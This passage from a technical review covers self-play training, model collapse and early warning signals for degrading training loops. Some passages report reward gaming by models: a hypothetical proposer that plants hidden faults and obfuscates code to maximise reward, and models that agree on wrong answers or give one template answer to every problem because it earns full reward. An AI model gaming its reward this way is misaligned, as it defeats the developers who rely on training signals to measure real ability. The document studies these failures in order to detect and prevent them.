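The run used 512 Nvidia H100 chips, 448 to generate attempts and 64 to update the model. It lasted 150 training steps and covered about 2.5 billion tokens. The gains show that the method works at 32B, but 150 steps are too few to show where they level off.

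AlphaProof, a theorem prover from Google DeepMind, learned from far more problems, though people had written most of them. According to the company's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), a version of its Gemini model translated about a million problems into formal statements. AlphaProof then spent weeks searching for proofs and disproofs in Lean, and used the AlphaZero algorithm to learn from each one it found. Because it could also learn from disproofs, a mistranslated problem could still be useful for training.

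At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, a separate geometry system, it scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. People first translated the problems into Lean by hand. Some solutions took up to three days, while contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours each.

During the contest, AlphaProof trained on self-generated variations of the problem it was trying to solve until it found a full solution. Bailey and colleagues report that a fixed Gemini model wrote the variations, a setup similar to their own version with an untrained proposer. Their version ran short of useful problems over a long run, but that shortage may matter less when a system spends only a few days on a single problem.

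| System | Model | Documented scale | Source of problems | Verifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-Guided Self-Play | 7B | 200 rounds, 6.3 million attempts | Trained proposer, aimed at 3,323 theorems | Lean |
| Self-play SWE-RL | 32B | 512 chips, 150 steps | Trained proposer, working in real software | Test suites |
| AlphaProof | Language model with search | Weeks of training, about a million translated problems | Mostly people, with generated variations during the contest | Lean |
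| DeepSeekMath-V2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17,503 contest problems | People | Trained model |

The two systems that learned mostly from human problems are evidence that practice with a good verifier scales well, but they provide little evidence about whether a proposer keeps improving as it grows.

Wei and colleagues give a reason to think more scale might not help. In chess, more self-play should bring both players closer to perfect play, but a proposer and a solver have different goals, and a capable enough proposer could earn its full reward while the solver learns nothing. In their system, the proposer does best when the solver succeeds about 20% of the time. The proposer could plant a fault that makes the program fail at random in 80% of runs, then scramble the code so thoroughly that the solver could never find the fault. The solver would still succeed 20% of the time but would have no way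 to improve.

A less devious proposer could have the same effect by setting longer and longer multiplications. It could always find a length that the solver gets right 20% of the time, so the solver would practise nothing else. Wei and colleagues therefore advise basing the proposer's problems on large and varied real-world material, and not letting training move it far from its original instructions. Their argument is theoretical, but the contrived theorems in the unguided Lean run are a mild version of what it predicts. If the argument is right, larger models will need tighter limits on the proposer, and people will have to set some of those limits.

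### Small open models and undisclosed large ones

Most published self-play loops use small open models. Cost is an obvious reason, since even the 7B theorem-proving run used up to 64 chips to generate its attempts. The companies with the largest models also disclose little about how they train them, and Chen and colleagues point out that outsiders see only what these companies choose to publish. The public record therefore has the least detail on the most advanced work. Methods can also be published long after the results are announced. Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof in July 2024 and published its methods in November 2025.

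The published results set a minimum for what is possible, because a company with more computing power can repeat anything that works on a 7B model. The causes of stalling also don't depend on model size in principle. A loop will reinforce any mistake its verifier accepts, and a solver learns nothing from problems it always or never solves. Experiments on small models can't settle how often these things happen in a very large model.

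The point at which a small model levels off doesn't reliably predict where a large one will. Song and colleagues found that the gap closed about as quickly at 72B as at 7B, but they tested older models that checked their own answers briefly and without outside help. A current system with long reasoning, a trained verifier and millions of programs to run differs in all of these respects. Outsiders also can't tell how much self-play has contributed to the progress of the best commercial models, because those models also benefit from more pretraining, human data and better engineering. If a company doesn't mention self-play, that isn't evidence that the method has failed or succeeded there.

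To test directly whether more scale helps, researchers could train several sizes of one model family with the same loop, continue each run until it stopped improving, and measure the results on problems kept out of training. Bailey and colleagues expect larger models to do better because larger models should write better problems, and they list testing this as future work.

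## What happens when models are trained repeatedly on their own text?

When a model writes a large amount of text and the next model is trained to imitate all of it unchecked, repeating the process tends to cause model collapse, a loss of variety and accuracy. Each model learns from a finite sample of what the previous one could have written, and whatever the sample misses is lost to every later model. This differs from the failures that rewards cause in self-play, where some answers are rewarded and others discarded, because here there is no reward to exploit.

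### The simplest case

Suppose we start with a normal distribution, the bell curve that roughly describes adult heights. We draw n values from it and fit a new bell curve by maximum likelihood, choosing the mean and variance that make those values most probable. Then we draw n values from the fitted curve, fit again, and repeat.

The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the values from their own mean. Values always lie closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the estimate comes out slightly too small on average:

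expected new variance = (1 − 1/n) × old variance

With n = 2, the expected variance falls by half each round, and with n = 100, it falls by 1%. After 100 rounds with n = 100, the expected variance is 0.99^100, or about 37%, of the original. The median is lower, at about 13%, because a few runs with unusually high variance pull the average up.

With n samples, statisticians usually correct the variance estimate by dividing by n − 1 instead of n, which removes the expected shrinkage. But Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that the variance still falls to zero eventually. This happens because random errors multiply from round to round. For example, a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the starting value. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) showed in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*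 that the fall takes on the order of n rounds, so it would be extremely slow with millions of samples.

The mean drifts too, because each fitted mean differs from the previous one by a small random amount and nothing corrects the difference. In the maximum-likelihood version, the expected squared drift equals the expected loss of variance. After many rounds, separate runs therefore produce narrow curves centered in different places.

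### Why rare cases go first

A similar model could generate words instead of heights, copying only how often each word appears in its training text. If a word appears once in a very large text, there is about a 37% chance that a generated text of the same length will leave it out. Its frequency is then zero, so it can't reappear in later rounds. A common word's frequency also changes a little each round, but the word usually takes many more rounds to disappear.

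Suresh and colleagues derived a formula for the chance that a word survives. For a rare word in a very large text, it gives roughly these values:

| Appearances in the original text | Still present after 10 rounds | Still present after 100 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 86% |

A language model does more than count words, so it may lose rare material more slowly or more quickly than this. It can learn how to use a rare word from similar ones, which may slow the loss, but it can also make errors that more data would not fix, which may speed it up. Shumailov and colleagues list two sources of such errors, in addition to the error from finite samples: a network too limited to represent the true distribution, and a training procedure that does not find the best fit.

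### The founding experiment

Shumailov and colleagues tested the effect on OPT-125m, a language model from Meta with 125 million weights. They first fine-tuned it on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For each block of 64 tokens in the training set, the model then generated the next 64, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset, and so on for nine rounds. They repeated the whole experiment five times.

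Perplexity is lower when a model predicts real text better. Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered it from 115 to 34, which means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. Training on generated text then raised perplexity by 20 to 28 points. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-round model continued with a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

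In a second version, each round also included a random 10% of the original data, and performance fell only slightly. These models trained for ten passes over the data instead of five, so the original data may not explain the whole difference.

More of the generated text became highly probable under the original model, while a small but growing share became text that the original model would almost never have produced. The researchers generated the text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation. This probably contributed to the shift toward probable text, because it would have made rare phrasings scarcer even with unlimited samples.

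### Keeping the original data

In the main version of that experiment, each new dataset replaced the last. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, asked what happens if the original data and every later dataset stay in the training set. They proved an answer for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If E is the error after the first round, the error after k rounds is

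- replacing the data: E × k
- accumulating the data: E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²)

The second sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, because the newest data make up only 1/k of the total by round k. Their noise therefore moves the fit only 1/k as much and changes the squared error only 1/k² as much.

Accumulation also gives later models more data to learn from. To separate this effect from that of keeping earlier data, Gerstgrasser and colleagues considered a dataset that grows at the same rate but comes entirely from the latest model. The error after k rounds of training is then roughly proportional to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k, which grows slowly but without limit.

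| Error relative to round 1 | Round 10 | Round 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replace | 10 | 100 |
| Replace with a growing synthetic dataset | About 2.9 | About 5.2 |
| Accumulate | 1.55 | 1.63 |

They then trained language models of 9 to 125 million weights from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so even the "real" data in this experiment came from models. Replacing the data raised the test error, while accumulating it held the error steady or lowered it. Accumulation worked less well for a model that generated faces, whose error still rose slowly. Details such as glasses seemed to disappear from the faces, though major features remained.

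Accumulating data means each round of training takes more compute. In *Collapse or Thrive?*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) therefore kept all the data but trained each model on a random sample of fixed size. Error rose faster than when models trained on all the data, but it usually levelled off. They also found that, for the bell curve with n = 100, the expected variance settles at about 98% of the original when each fit uses all the accumulated data.

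### The counter-result

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a much gloomier conclusion from a similar regression problem. Their approximate formula for the error on real data is

error ≈ σ²d/n + p²c²

Here σ² is the noise in the data, d is the number of quantities to estimate and n is the total number of examples. p is the share of examples that are synthetic, and c² measures how far the relationship in the synthetic data is from the true one. More data shrinks the first term but not the second. If σ² and c² are both 1 and 10% of the data is synthetic, the error cannot fall below 0.01, however large the dataset.

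Dohmatob and colleagues say that even 1% synthetic data can cause collapse, by which they mean that extra data stops helping. This is much milder than a model producing nonsense. In one example with 1% synthetic data, the minimum error is only 0.0001. They also trained small GPT-2 models on mixtures of original and generated stories. Moderate amounts of generated text slowed improvement, and they expected it to level off eventually.

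The two theorems have different assumptions and different standards of success. Gerstgrasser and colleagues assume that the only errors in synthetic data are random noise passed on from earlier fits, and they ask whether error stays bounded over many rounds. Dohmatob and colleagues assume a fixed share of synthetic data with a fixed fault, and they ask whether error in a single round approaches zero as the dataset grows. An error that settles at a low but nonzero level meets the first standard but not the second.

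The theorems are compatible. Suppose a model learns from a fixed set of real examples and then writes unlimited data for a successor. Under Dohmatob and colleagues' formula, the successor's error settles at roughly the first model's, which is within Gerstgrasser and colleagues' bound. The synthetic data doesn't make the successor much worse than the first model, but it can't replace real examples the first model never had.

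Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. When an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then stayed flat, one group called it collapse and another said the model had avoided collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that a catastrophic rise in average error is unlikely because developers keep their old data and filter new data. They expect some rare material to disappear, but say nobody knows how much or how quickly.

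### OLMo-2 trained on its own text

Most of these experiments used very small models, but *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) used the 7B and 13B versions of OLMo-2. In each of three rounds, the current model generated a billion tokens and was then further pretrained on them. It started each text either with no prompt or with the first 3 or 64 tokens of a real document. The task score is an average over six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and reading.

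| Model and opening | Task score, before → after 3 rounds | Perplexity, before → after 3 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7B, no opening | 59.9 → 58.6 | 11.04 → 11.84 |
| 7B, 3 tokens | 59.9 → 58.4 | 11.04 → 11.99 |
| 7B, 64 tokens | 59.9 → 59.0 | 11.04 → 12.01 |
| 13B, no opening | 65.3 → 63.6 | 9.61 → 10.24 |
| 13B, 3 tokens | 65.3 → 63.1 | 9.61 → 10.07 |
| 13B, 64 tokens | 65.3 → 63.6 | 9.61 → 10.12 |

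The average task score never rose above its starting value. Perplexity improved once, falling from 9.61 to 9.32 in the first round for the 13B model with no opening. That gain is doubtful because in a second set of measurements in the same paper, perplexity rose slightly after the same step, from 10.50 to 10.60.

The declines are small, one to two points over three rounds, and "collapse" is a strong word for them. A control run on a billion tokens of real text from OLMo-2's second training stage raised the 7B model's score to 60.6, so the setup could produce gains. The same control did not change the 13B model's task score of 65.3, although its perplexity improved. The evidence therefore suggests that training on its own text harmed the larger model, while training on real text did not.

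Nakamura and colleagues also had the 7B model write three times as much text, ranked it by the model's own perplexity, and kept only the lowest, middle or highest third. None of these filters helped. The researchers conclude that successful self-improvement probably depends on human-designed pipelines that "inject external intelligence" rather than on the model refining itself.

### Does an outside check change the result?

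Nakamura and colleagues didn't test a pipeline with an outside check, so their explanation for other groups' successes is an inference. Their only filter measured how predictable a text was to the model that wrote it, which is a poor indicator of whether the text is true or useful.

Other experiments support the idea that outside information matters. In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), a model learned arithmetic from another model's answers. When nothing checked those answers, the new model ended up worse than the one that wrote them, even with 50 times as much data as the older model had learned from. Even a poor check was enough for the new model to overtake the older one. This happened when the check's quality reached about 0.6, on a scale where 0.5 is random selection and 1 is perfect.

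In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and then retrained it 40 times on its own output. When a verifier rejected poor images in each round, the digits became about as clear as those from a generator trained on 60,000 real images. Without the verifier, they deteriorated badly.

Their theory also predicts a limit. Suppose the correct value of some quantity is 2.0, but the verifier accepts answers close to 2.1. A model that starts at 2.6 will improve until it reaches about 2.1, while one that starts at 2.02 will get worse. A stricter verifier changes how fast this happens but not where the model ends up. Early gains can therefore stop or reverse if the verifier is biased. *Spend Wisely* (2025) reports a similar pattern in practice. When a reward model filtered the data and the amount stayed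 the same each round, performance first rose and then fell. Using more data in each successive round generally gave steadier gains.

These results support Nakamura and colleagues' claim that outside information is valuable, but "human-designed" is too broad an explanation, because people also designed the unsuccessful OLMo-2 pipeline. Absolute Zero's outside information came from a Python interpreter, which can check any number of programs without further human work. R-Zero improved without outside information, though that may only have been sharpening. A direct test would train the same OLMo-2 models on three equally large sets of their own text: one unfiltered, one selected at random from a larger pool, and one selected by an outside check.

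### What an evaluator should record

The first thing to record is how much real data each training round contains, both as a number of examples and as a share of the total. Kazdan and colleagues found that the number and the share independently affected the result when they fine-tuned a 2B model. Adding some synthetic examples helped when there were about 1,000 real examples or fewer, but almost always hurt when there were more. No generally safe share of real data is known. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) treats the amount needed as an open question and cites evidence that small fixed shares are not enough.

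The evaluator should also record whether each round's data replaces earlier data, is added to it, or goes into a pool from which training takes a fixed-size sample. The record should say whether each model starts from the previous model's weights or the original ones, because inherited weights can carry errors forward even when the data is new. It should also include the sampling settings. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' runs where new data replaced old, error rose faster when the models sampled at a lower temperature, which favours likely words.

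Researchers need several measures of variety, because text can keep a wide vocabulary while its sentence structures or topics narrow. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) cites work that found declines in the variety of vocabulary, sentence structure and topics. Nakamura and colleagues measured the average similarity between pairs of texts and found no consistent link with task scores, but that average would barely change if a few unusual topics disappeared.

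Rare cases need their own test because overall accuracy can hide a large drop in performance on them. If they make up 1% of a test set and accuracy on them falls from 60% to 20%, that lowers overall accuracy by only 0.4 points, which is easily mistaken for noise. The evaluator should choose the rare cases from the original data before the first round, include enough of them to measure accuracy reliably, and report their score separately after every round.

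## How does self-play training collapse, and which signals give warning?

Models that only imitate their own text usually get worse gradually. Self-play can fail much faster, because it trains the model to increase its reward, and a badly designed reward can give wrong answers the highest reward. In some of the experiments below, a model lost almost all its ability within a few hundred training steps while its reward went up.

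### The data gate experiments

Pu and colleagues ran the most direct test of what keeps a loop stable. Qwen3-4B-Base played both roles, writing short Python programs as proposer and predicting their output as solver. The researchers varied three things:

- The solver's reward. The grounded version paid 1 for matching the output that Python produced. The self-consistency version paid each answer the share of 16 attempts that gave the same answer.
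- The proposer's reward. Both versions paid 1 minus the solver's success rate, so harder tasks earned more. The grounded version judged success by Python's output, and the other version by the output that the proposer claimed.
- The data gate. When it was off, any response that the system could parse entered training, not just programs that ran and gave consistent output.

They ran seven of the eight combinations and repeated all seven on a twin task in their invented language. The starting scores were about 14% in Python and 53% on the twin task.

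| Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Gate | Python accuracy | Twin task accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grounded | Grounded | On | 71% | 61% |
| Grounded | Self-consistency | On | 67% | 63% |
| Own claim | Self-consistency | On | 67% | 60% |
| Grounded | Grounded | Off | 0.2% | 50% |
| Own claim | Grounded | Off | 0.6% | 58% |
| Grounded | Self-consistency | Off | 0.2% | 38% |
| Own claim | Self-consistency | Off | 0.7% | 18% |

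The Python results split entirely by gate, regardless of the rewards. The same split appeared when the model predicted a program's input and when it wrote code, two tasks it had not practised.

Pu and colleagues conclude that what enters training matters more for stability than how the system rewards it. But their gate is an outside check. In the third run, neither reward used the correct outputs, but Python still guaranteed that each problem had a definite correct output. R-Zero has no equivalent check for maths problems written in words, so the result doesn't show that self-consistency rewards are safe for those problems.

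### Why wrong answers can earn full reward

Suppose six of 16 attempts give the same wrong answer, four give the right answer, and the other six are all different. Under the self-consistency reward, the shared wrong answer earns 6/16, or 0.375, the right answer earns 0.25, and each of the others earns about 0.06. Training strengthens answers that earn more than the average, which is 0.23 here, so it strengthens the wrong answer most. As the wrong answer becomes more common, the average rises, and the right answer's reward soon falls below it. Once all 16 attempts agree, each earns the full reward, so the learning signal is zero and training can't correct the error.

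Pu and colleagues tracked collapse through the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy. In the Python runs that used a self-consistency reward and no gate, the gap reached nearly 1 within about 200 steps, meaning the model earned almost full reward while getting almost everything wrong. Ambiguous programs, which have no definite output, made this worse. They have no right answer to draw the solver away from a shared guess, and they earned more reward than clean programs.

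Grounded solvers collapsed in Python for a different reason. Without the gate, the proposer wrote programs whose output depended on the order Python listed a set or the way it displayed a decimal. A solver could understand such a program perfectly and still fail to match the recorded output. The twin task doesn't have this ambiguity, so the grounded reward stayed meaningful and those solvers stayed at about their starting accuracy. Solvers with self-consistency rewards still got worse, so agreement on wrong answers is a problem even when every task is clear.

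Each twin-task score comes from 150 test problems, so differences of up to about 10 points could be due to chance. The falls to 38% and 18% are larger than that, but the gains with the gate are not. Pu and colleagues call the gate redundant for grounded solvers on this task. Those solvers didn't collapse without it, but they didn't clearly learn anything either.

They also report that when the solver had a self-consistency reward and there was no gate, a grounded proposer made the Python run collapse sooner, which they call a paradox. They suggest that the solver's answers converge more easily on clean, well-structured tasks. On the twin task, however, the run with the grounded proposer ended higher, at 38% against 18%. They report only one result for each combination, so the effect needs repeating.

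### A leaking gate

A real filter will let some bad problems through, so Pu and colleagues also tested gates that admitted a fixed share of the programs that failed the check. Neither role had a grounded reward in these runs.

With a 5% leak, the gap between reward and accuracy in training widened from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on held-out problems of the practised kind barely moved, from 67.4% to 66.8%. Held-out accuracy was still 65.1% with a 20% leak but only 0.4% with a 40% leak. This collapse did not show in the average over a wider mix of tests, which was 32.9% with the 40% leak, slightly above its starting value of 31.3%. Comparing that average with the 61.9% from the run with no leak would have exposed the problem.

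The gap was therefore sensitive to small leaks, but that does not make it an early warning within a single run. At 5% and 20%, the training signal had already diverged from the truth, yet accuracy did not collapse. An evaluator who stopped every run with a widening gap would have stopped some that were still fine.

Another run used a strict gate for 150 steps and then a 5% leak. By step 450, its accuracy was 42.0%, compared with 67.4% for the run that kept the strict gate throughout. But the run with a 5% leak from the beginning finished at 66.8%. Either a leak does more harm when it starts midway, or results vary a lot between runs.

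Training stayed stable under the strict gate, but the solver stopped improving after about step 440. It had learned quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly as it practised stored problems. By the end, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks qualified for training. Loosening the gate didn't help, because the main obstacle was finding tasks of the right difficulty. The share of tasks that qualified rose only in runs where the solver had collapsed, so a sudden rise in that share can be a warning sign.

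### Template answers

Self-consistency training can collapse even without a bad proposer, on problems that people wrote. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 17,398 competition problems, using the most common of 32 answers to each problem as its label. Accuracy on other competitions at first rose about as fast as it did with correct labels. It peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while accuracy kept rising with correct labels. The early rise is weak evidence that voting taught the model much, because the same model gained 21 points on MATH-500 from random rewards.

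After the collapse, the model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports a milder case. A 3B model correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave its final answer as 0. On a question about a spinning wheel, it derived the right formula and again answered 0. All its attempts at each problem agreed, so both answers earned full reward. As Shafayat and colleagues point out, giving one answer to everything is an optimal strategy under this reward, so the reward provides no signal to correct it during further training.

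*Co-rewarding* (2025) reports sharp declines under majority voting in three more Qwen models. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) nevertheless argues that voting can sometimes replace verification, but describes when training without labels works as an open question.

In Shafayat and colleagues' run, the reward and the KL divergence from the base model (a measure of how far the model's word choices have moved) both jumped as accuracy began to fall. These signals help diagnose a collapse, but they gave little or no advance warning. A small set of problems with known answers was enough to find the peak in accuracy and stop training there.

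Another approach is to reward variety. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, analysed a simple model of training on one problem with n possible answers. The score that determines answer i's probability, pᵢ, changes at the rate

pᵢ(pᵢ − S) + c(1/n − pᵢ)

S is the chance that two random attempts agree, and c is the strength of a pull towards making all answers equally likely. The first term strengthens answers whose probability is above S and weakens the rest, so if the pull is too weak, the answer that leads early comes to dominate, whether or not it is correct. With ten possible answers, training almost always settles mainly on one answer if c is below 0.1, and always spreads probability across the answers if c is above about 0.28. Between these values, the result depends on the starting probabilities, and a weaker pull is enough to prevent collapse if it begins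 before one answer dominates.

A training incentive that treats all answers alike can keep the model producing a correct answer some of the time, but it can't make that answer overtake a more common wrong one. When Hwang and Hwang added a bonus for rare answers to real training on MATH-500, the bonus prevented collapse and raised pass@32 but lowered pass@1.

### Learnable information gain

Comparing reward with accuracy requires correct answers for at least a sample of problems. Two groups have tried to measure whether the data in each round still contains anything for the model to learn, which doesn't require correct answers.

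Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, distinguish learnable structure from noise. A page of random digits is hard to predict but teaches nothing reusable, and a thousand copies of "2 + 2 = 4" teach almost nothing after the first. To estimate the learnable part, called epiplexity, they train a model on the data, record its prediction error the first time it sees each example, and subtract its error on the same examples after training. They take the result from the stage of training that gives the most compact overall description of the data.

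Liu and colleagues then ran Absolute Zero's method on a 3B model for nine iterations. On tasks that ask for a program's input, the solver's reward rose from 0.15 to 0.94, while epiplexity moved between about 49,000 and 183,000 bits with no steady trend. They conclude that a rising reward can't show whether a loop is still producing useful data.

That conclusion is reasonable, but the measure also looks unstable. On tasks that require a whole program, all nine values were either about 76,000 bits or about 460,000 to 474,000. A small change in the data may make the procedure select a different stage of training, which could multiply the result by six. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is not yet widely validated.

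Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, use a simpler measure, which they call learnable information gain. After each round, they fine-tune a small language model with 160 million weights on that round's questions and answers. They then test how well it predicts the next round's:

gain in round t = cost of round t's data − cost of round t − 1's data

The loss is the average negative log-probability per token, so text that is harder to predict has a higher loss. The gain is the loss on the new data minus the loss on the old data, both computed with the small model fitted to round t − 1. If the loss is 1.2 on the old data and 1.5 on the new data, the gain is 0.3. If the new round looks just like the old one, the gain is zero. The alarm goes off when the gain falls below a tenth of its first value, and training stops if it stays there for two rounds in a row.

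Despite its name, this metric measures novelty. Random text is hard to predict, so the gain could stay high if the proposer started writing nonsense, even as the solver collapsed. The metric is better suited to a loop that is running out of new material than to one like Pu and colleagues' ungated runs, where the new material was bad.

### The 15-round run

Wang and colleagues illustrate the measure with a 15-round maths run on Qwen3-4B-Base. The gain reached zero in round 3, one round before accuracy peaked at 43.0%. By the end of the run, accuracy had fallen to 28.9%. They date the decline from round 9, though in their own figures accuracy was already down to 38.3% in round 8. Four other signals fluctuated without giving a clear warning: the variance of the rewards, the model's entropy (how widely it spreads its probability over possible next words), and two measures of variety in the text.

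The model also found fewer ways to solve each problem. Between rounds 4 and 15, pass@8 fell from 75.4% to 55.6%, and the average number of distinct correct solutions among eight attempts fell from 2.6 to 1.4.

The main text calls this run R-Zero, but the appendix describes a simplified loop that checked answers against correct ones. If the appendix is right, wrong majority votes can't explain the decline. A separate run with R-Zero itself peaked much later, at round 9. The table gives accuracy for six methods under different stopping rules, with the chosen round in brackets. R-Diverse is a variant of R-Zero designed to generate more varied problems.

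| Method | Best round | Stopped by information gain | Stopped by a labelled test | Round 15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stripped-down loop | 43.0 (4) | 43.0 (4) | 43.0 (4) | 28.9 |
| STaR | 45.4 (9) | 44.9 (6) | 45.2 (8) | 36.4 |
| SPIN | 47.6 (7) | 46.6 (6) | 47.6 (7) | 37.4 |
| Absolute Zero | 48.3 (9) | 47.2 (7) | 48.1 (8) | 41.6 |
| R-Zero | 48.7 (9) | 47.9 (8) | 48.6 (10) | 44.3 |
| R-Diverse | 49.9 (8) | 48.4 (7) | 49.6 (9) | 45.5 |

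Every method's performance declined if training ran long enough, and stopping a little early lost far less performance than continuing to round 15. The information-gain stopping rule kept most of the peak performance without using any labels. Choosing when to stop with an ordinary test with known answers worked as well or better for all six methods, so the new measure is most useful where no such test is available.

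The absolute scores are puzzlingly low, since the same paper reports 68% on MATH-500 for the untrained model. These runs evidently used harder problems or stricter marking. If the marking was stricter, some of the decline could come from incorrectly formatted answers.

With the same threshold, the alarm also came one round before the peak for a Llama model in maths and for Qwen in coding. When Wang and colleagues switched a run from maths to code partway through, the alarm came too late, two rounds after the peak. Refitting the small model on the first round of code fixed this.

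### Narrowing curricula

A proposer can write thousands of valid problems that are nearly all the same. *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (Mishra, 2026) reports a rerun of R-Zero in which the generated problems became less varied. Mishra sorted an existing collection of maths problems into 128 groups by meaning, then counted how many groups the generated problems fell into. The untrained model's problems covered 89 groups. After four rounds of R-Zero, the trained model's covered 65, and the ten largest groups held 79.5% of the generated problems, up from 61.2%.

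One group held 951 problems, well over a third of the total. In almost all of them, the task was to find the smallest n that makes one polynomial divisible by another, with small changes to the polynomials from problem to problem. R-Zero's repetition penalty compares only wording within one batch, so it misses problems with the same structure but different wording, and repetition from one round to the next. The contrived theorems in Self-Guided Self-Play arose in a similar way.

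Mishra's remedy gives the proposer extra reward for problems in groups it has rarely visited, and starts each round's proposer from the latest solver. Coverage rose to 107 groups, but accuracy on MATH-500 rose only from 79.6% to 81.0%. Large changes in variety may therefore have small effects on accuracy, at least over four rounds. The same software both rewarded and measured variety, which probably inflates the result, and Mishra tested only one base model. The experiment also does not show whether narrowing comes before a fall in accuracy.

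### Rise and collapse under continued training

Training can collapse even when the problems are fixed and the grader is reliable. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on competitive programming, with rewards from a program that ran the code. In one 200-step run, the success rate rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 steps and then fell almost to zero. The success rate also rose and then fell in shorter runs with several random seeds.

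A common safeguard is to penalise the model for moving too far from a reference version. Lin compared training with and without a strong penalty over three consecutive 50-step stages. The stages ended at 6%, 75% and 22% without the penalty, and at 7%, 10% and 8% with it. Lin attributes the difference to the penalty tying each new stage to a model that had already deteriorated.

Restarting from an earlier checkpoint worked better. Another 20 steps from the step-50 checkpoint ended at 81%, while 20 steps from the step-150 checkpoint ended at zero. In a series of 20-step stages, scores typically began to fall around step 17, so a test at the end of the stage could detect the fall only after it had happened. Monitoring every step, restarting from the best checkpoint and shortening the next stage raised the average final score from 11.8% to 22.2%. Switching to GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning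 algorithm, gave 20.7% without these measures, but scores still fell about 17 points from their peak within each stage.

Lin used sets of only 50 training problems and, for most runs, a basic algorithm, which may have made collapse more likely. But Bailey and colleagues' theorem-proving run was still making progress after 200 rounds. Collapse is a risk to monitor during long training, but these experiments don't show that it eventually happens in every run.

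### How well the warning signs have been tested

A fair test of a warning signal fixes the alarm rule before applying it to new runs, including some that stay healthy. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) did this for agents that earned part of their reward through predictions. Its rule raised an alarm only when entropy was falling, predictions were nearly perfect and episodes were close to their maximum length, all at the same time. The researchers set the thresholds on four collapsed runs. The rule then caught all three new collapses of the same kind, 73, 53 and 13 steps ahead, with at most one false alarm in 11 healthy runs.

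That rule can't transfer to self-play unchanged, because one of its conditions applies only to prediction rewards. Of the signs below, learnable information gain is the closest to such a test, since Wang and colleagues kept its threshold fixed in new settings. But all their runs eventually declined, so nobody knows how often the threshold would stop a run that would have kept improving.

| Failure | Mechanism | Warning sign | How well tested |
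| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement on wrong answers | Shared answers earn reward whether or not they are right | Reward rises away from accuracy on a checked sample | Controlled runs on one 4B model; the gap also widened in runs that didn't collapse |
| Ambiguous problems | Outputs vary, so even a grounded reward becomes uninformative | More generated programs fail or change their output when run again | Strong evidence for the cause; no test of the sign as an alarm |
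| Template answers | One answer to every problem guarantees agreement | Reward and KL divergence jump; unrelated problems get the same answer | The jumps came as accuracy fell, with little or no lead time |
| Exhausted curriculum | New problems resemble old ones or have the wrong difficulty | Information gain near zero; very few proposals qualify | Gain fell before the peak in six methods, tested by its designers; the share that qualifies comes from one group's runs |
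| Narrowing curriculum | The proposer repeats a type of problem that earns reward | Problems cover fewer topics | One R-Zero rerun over four rounds; lead time unknown |
| Rise and collapse | Continued training over-optimises on a fixed set of problems | Held-out accuracy drops from its peak | Several seeds and two model sizes; the drop is sudden, so checks must be frequent |

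## How should an evaluator run the measurement?

There is no standard procedure for measuring self-directed improvement. The steps below combine published practices, and few studies follow all of them. The evaluator first decides whether to test for improvement in the model or in the system's ability to improve itself, because the two need different experiments.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, set out the evidence that each kind of claim needs. They then checked 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement:

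| Claim | Evidence needed | Studies with the key experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The final system is better | A gain on tasks that played no part in any choice, scored by an independent grader | 54 of 90 (for the separate tasks) |
| Gains build up over rounds | Test scores from successive rounds | 27 of the 45 that claim it |
| The loop works repeatedly | At least two full reruns, each tested | 20 of 90 |
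| The system gets better at improving | Earlier and later improvers, given the same starting system and budget | 4 of the 26 that claim it |
| That advantage keeps growing | The same comparison, repeated over a stated period | Not counted |

These counts are probably too high. An AI assistant did most of the classifying. In a random sample that people also classified, only 45% of the studies used separate test tasks and 14% tested reruns.

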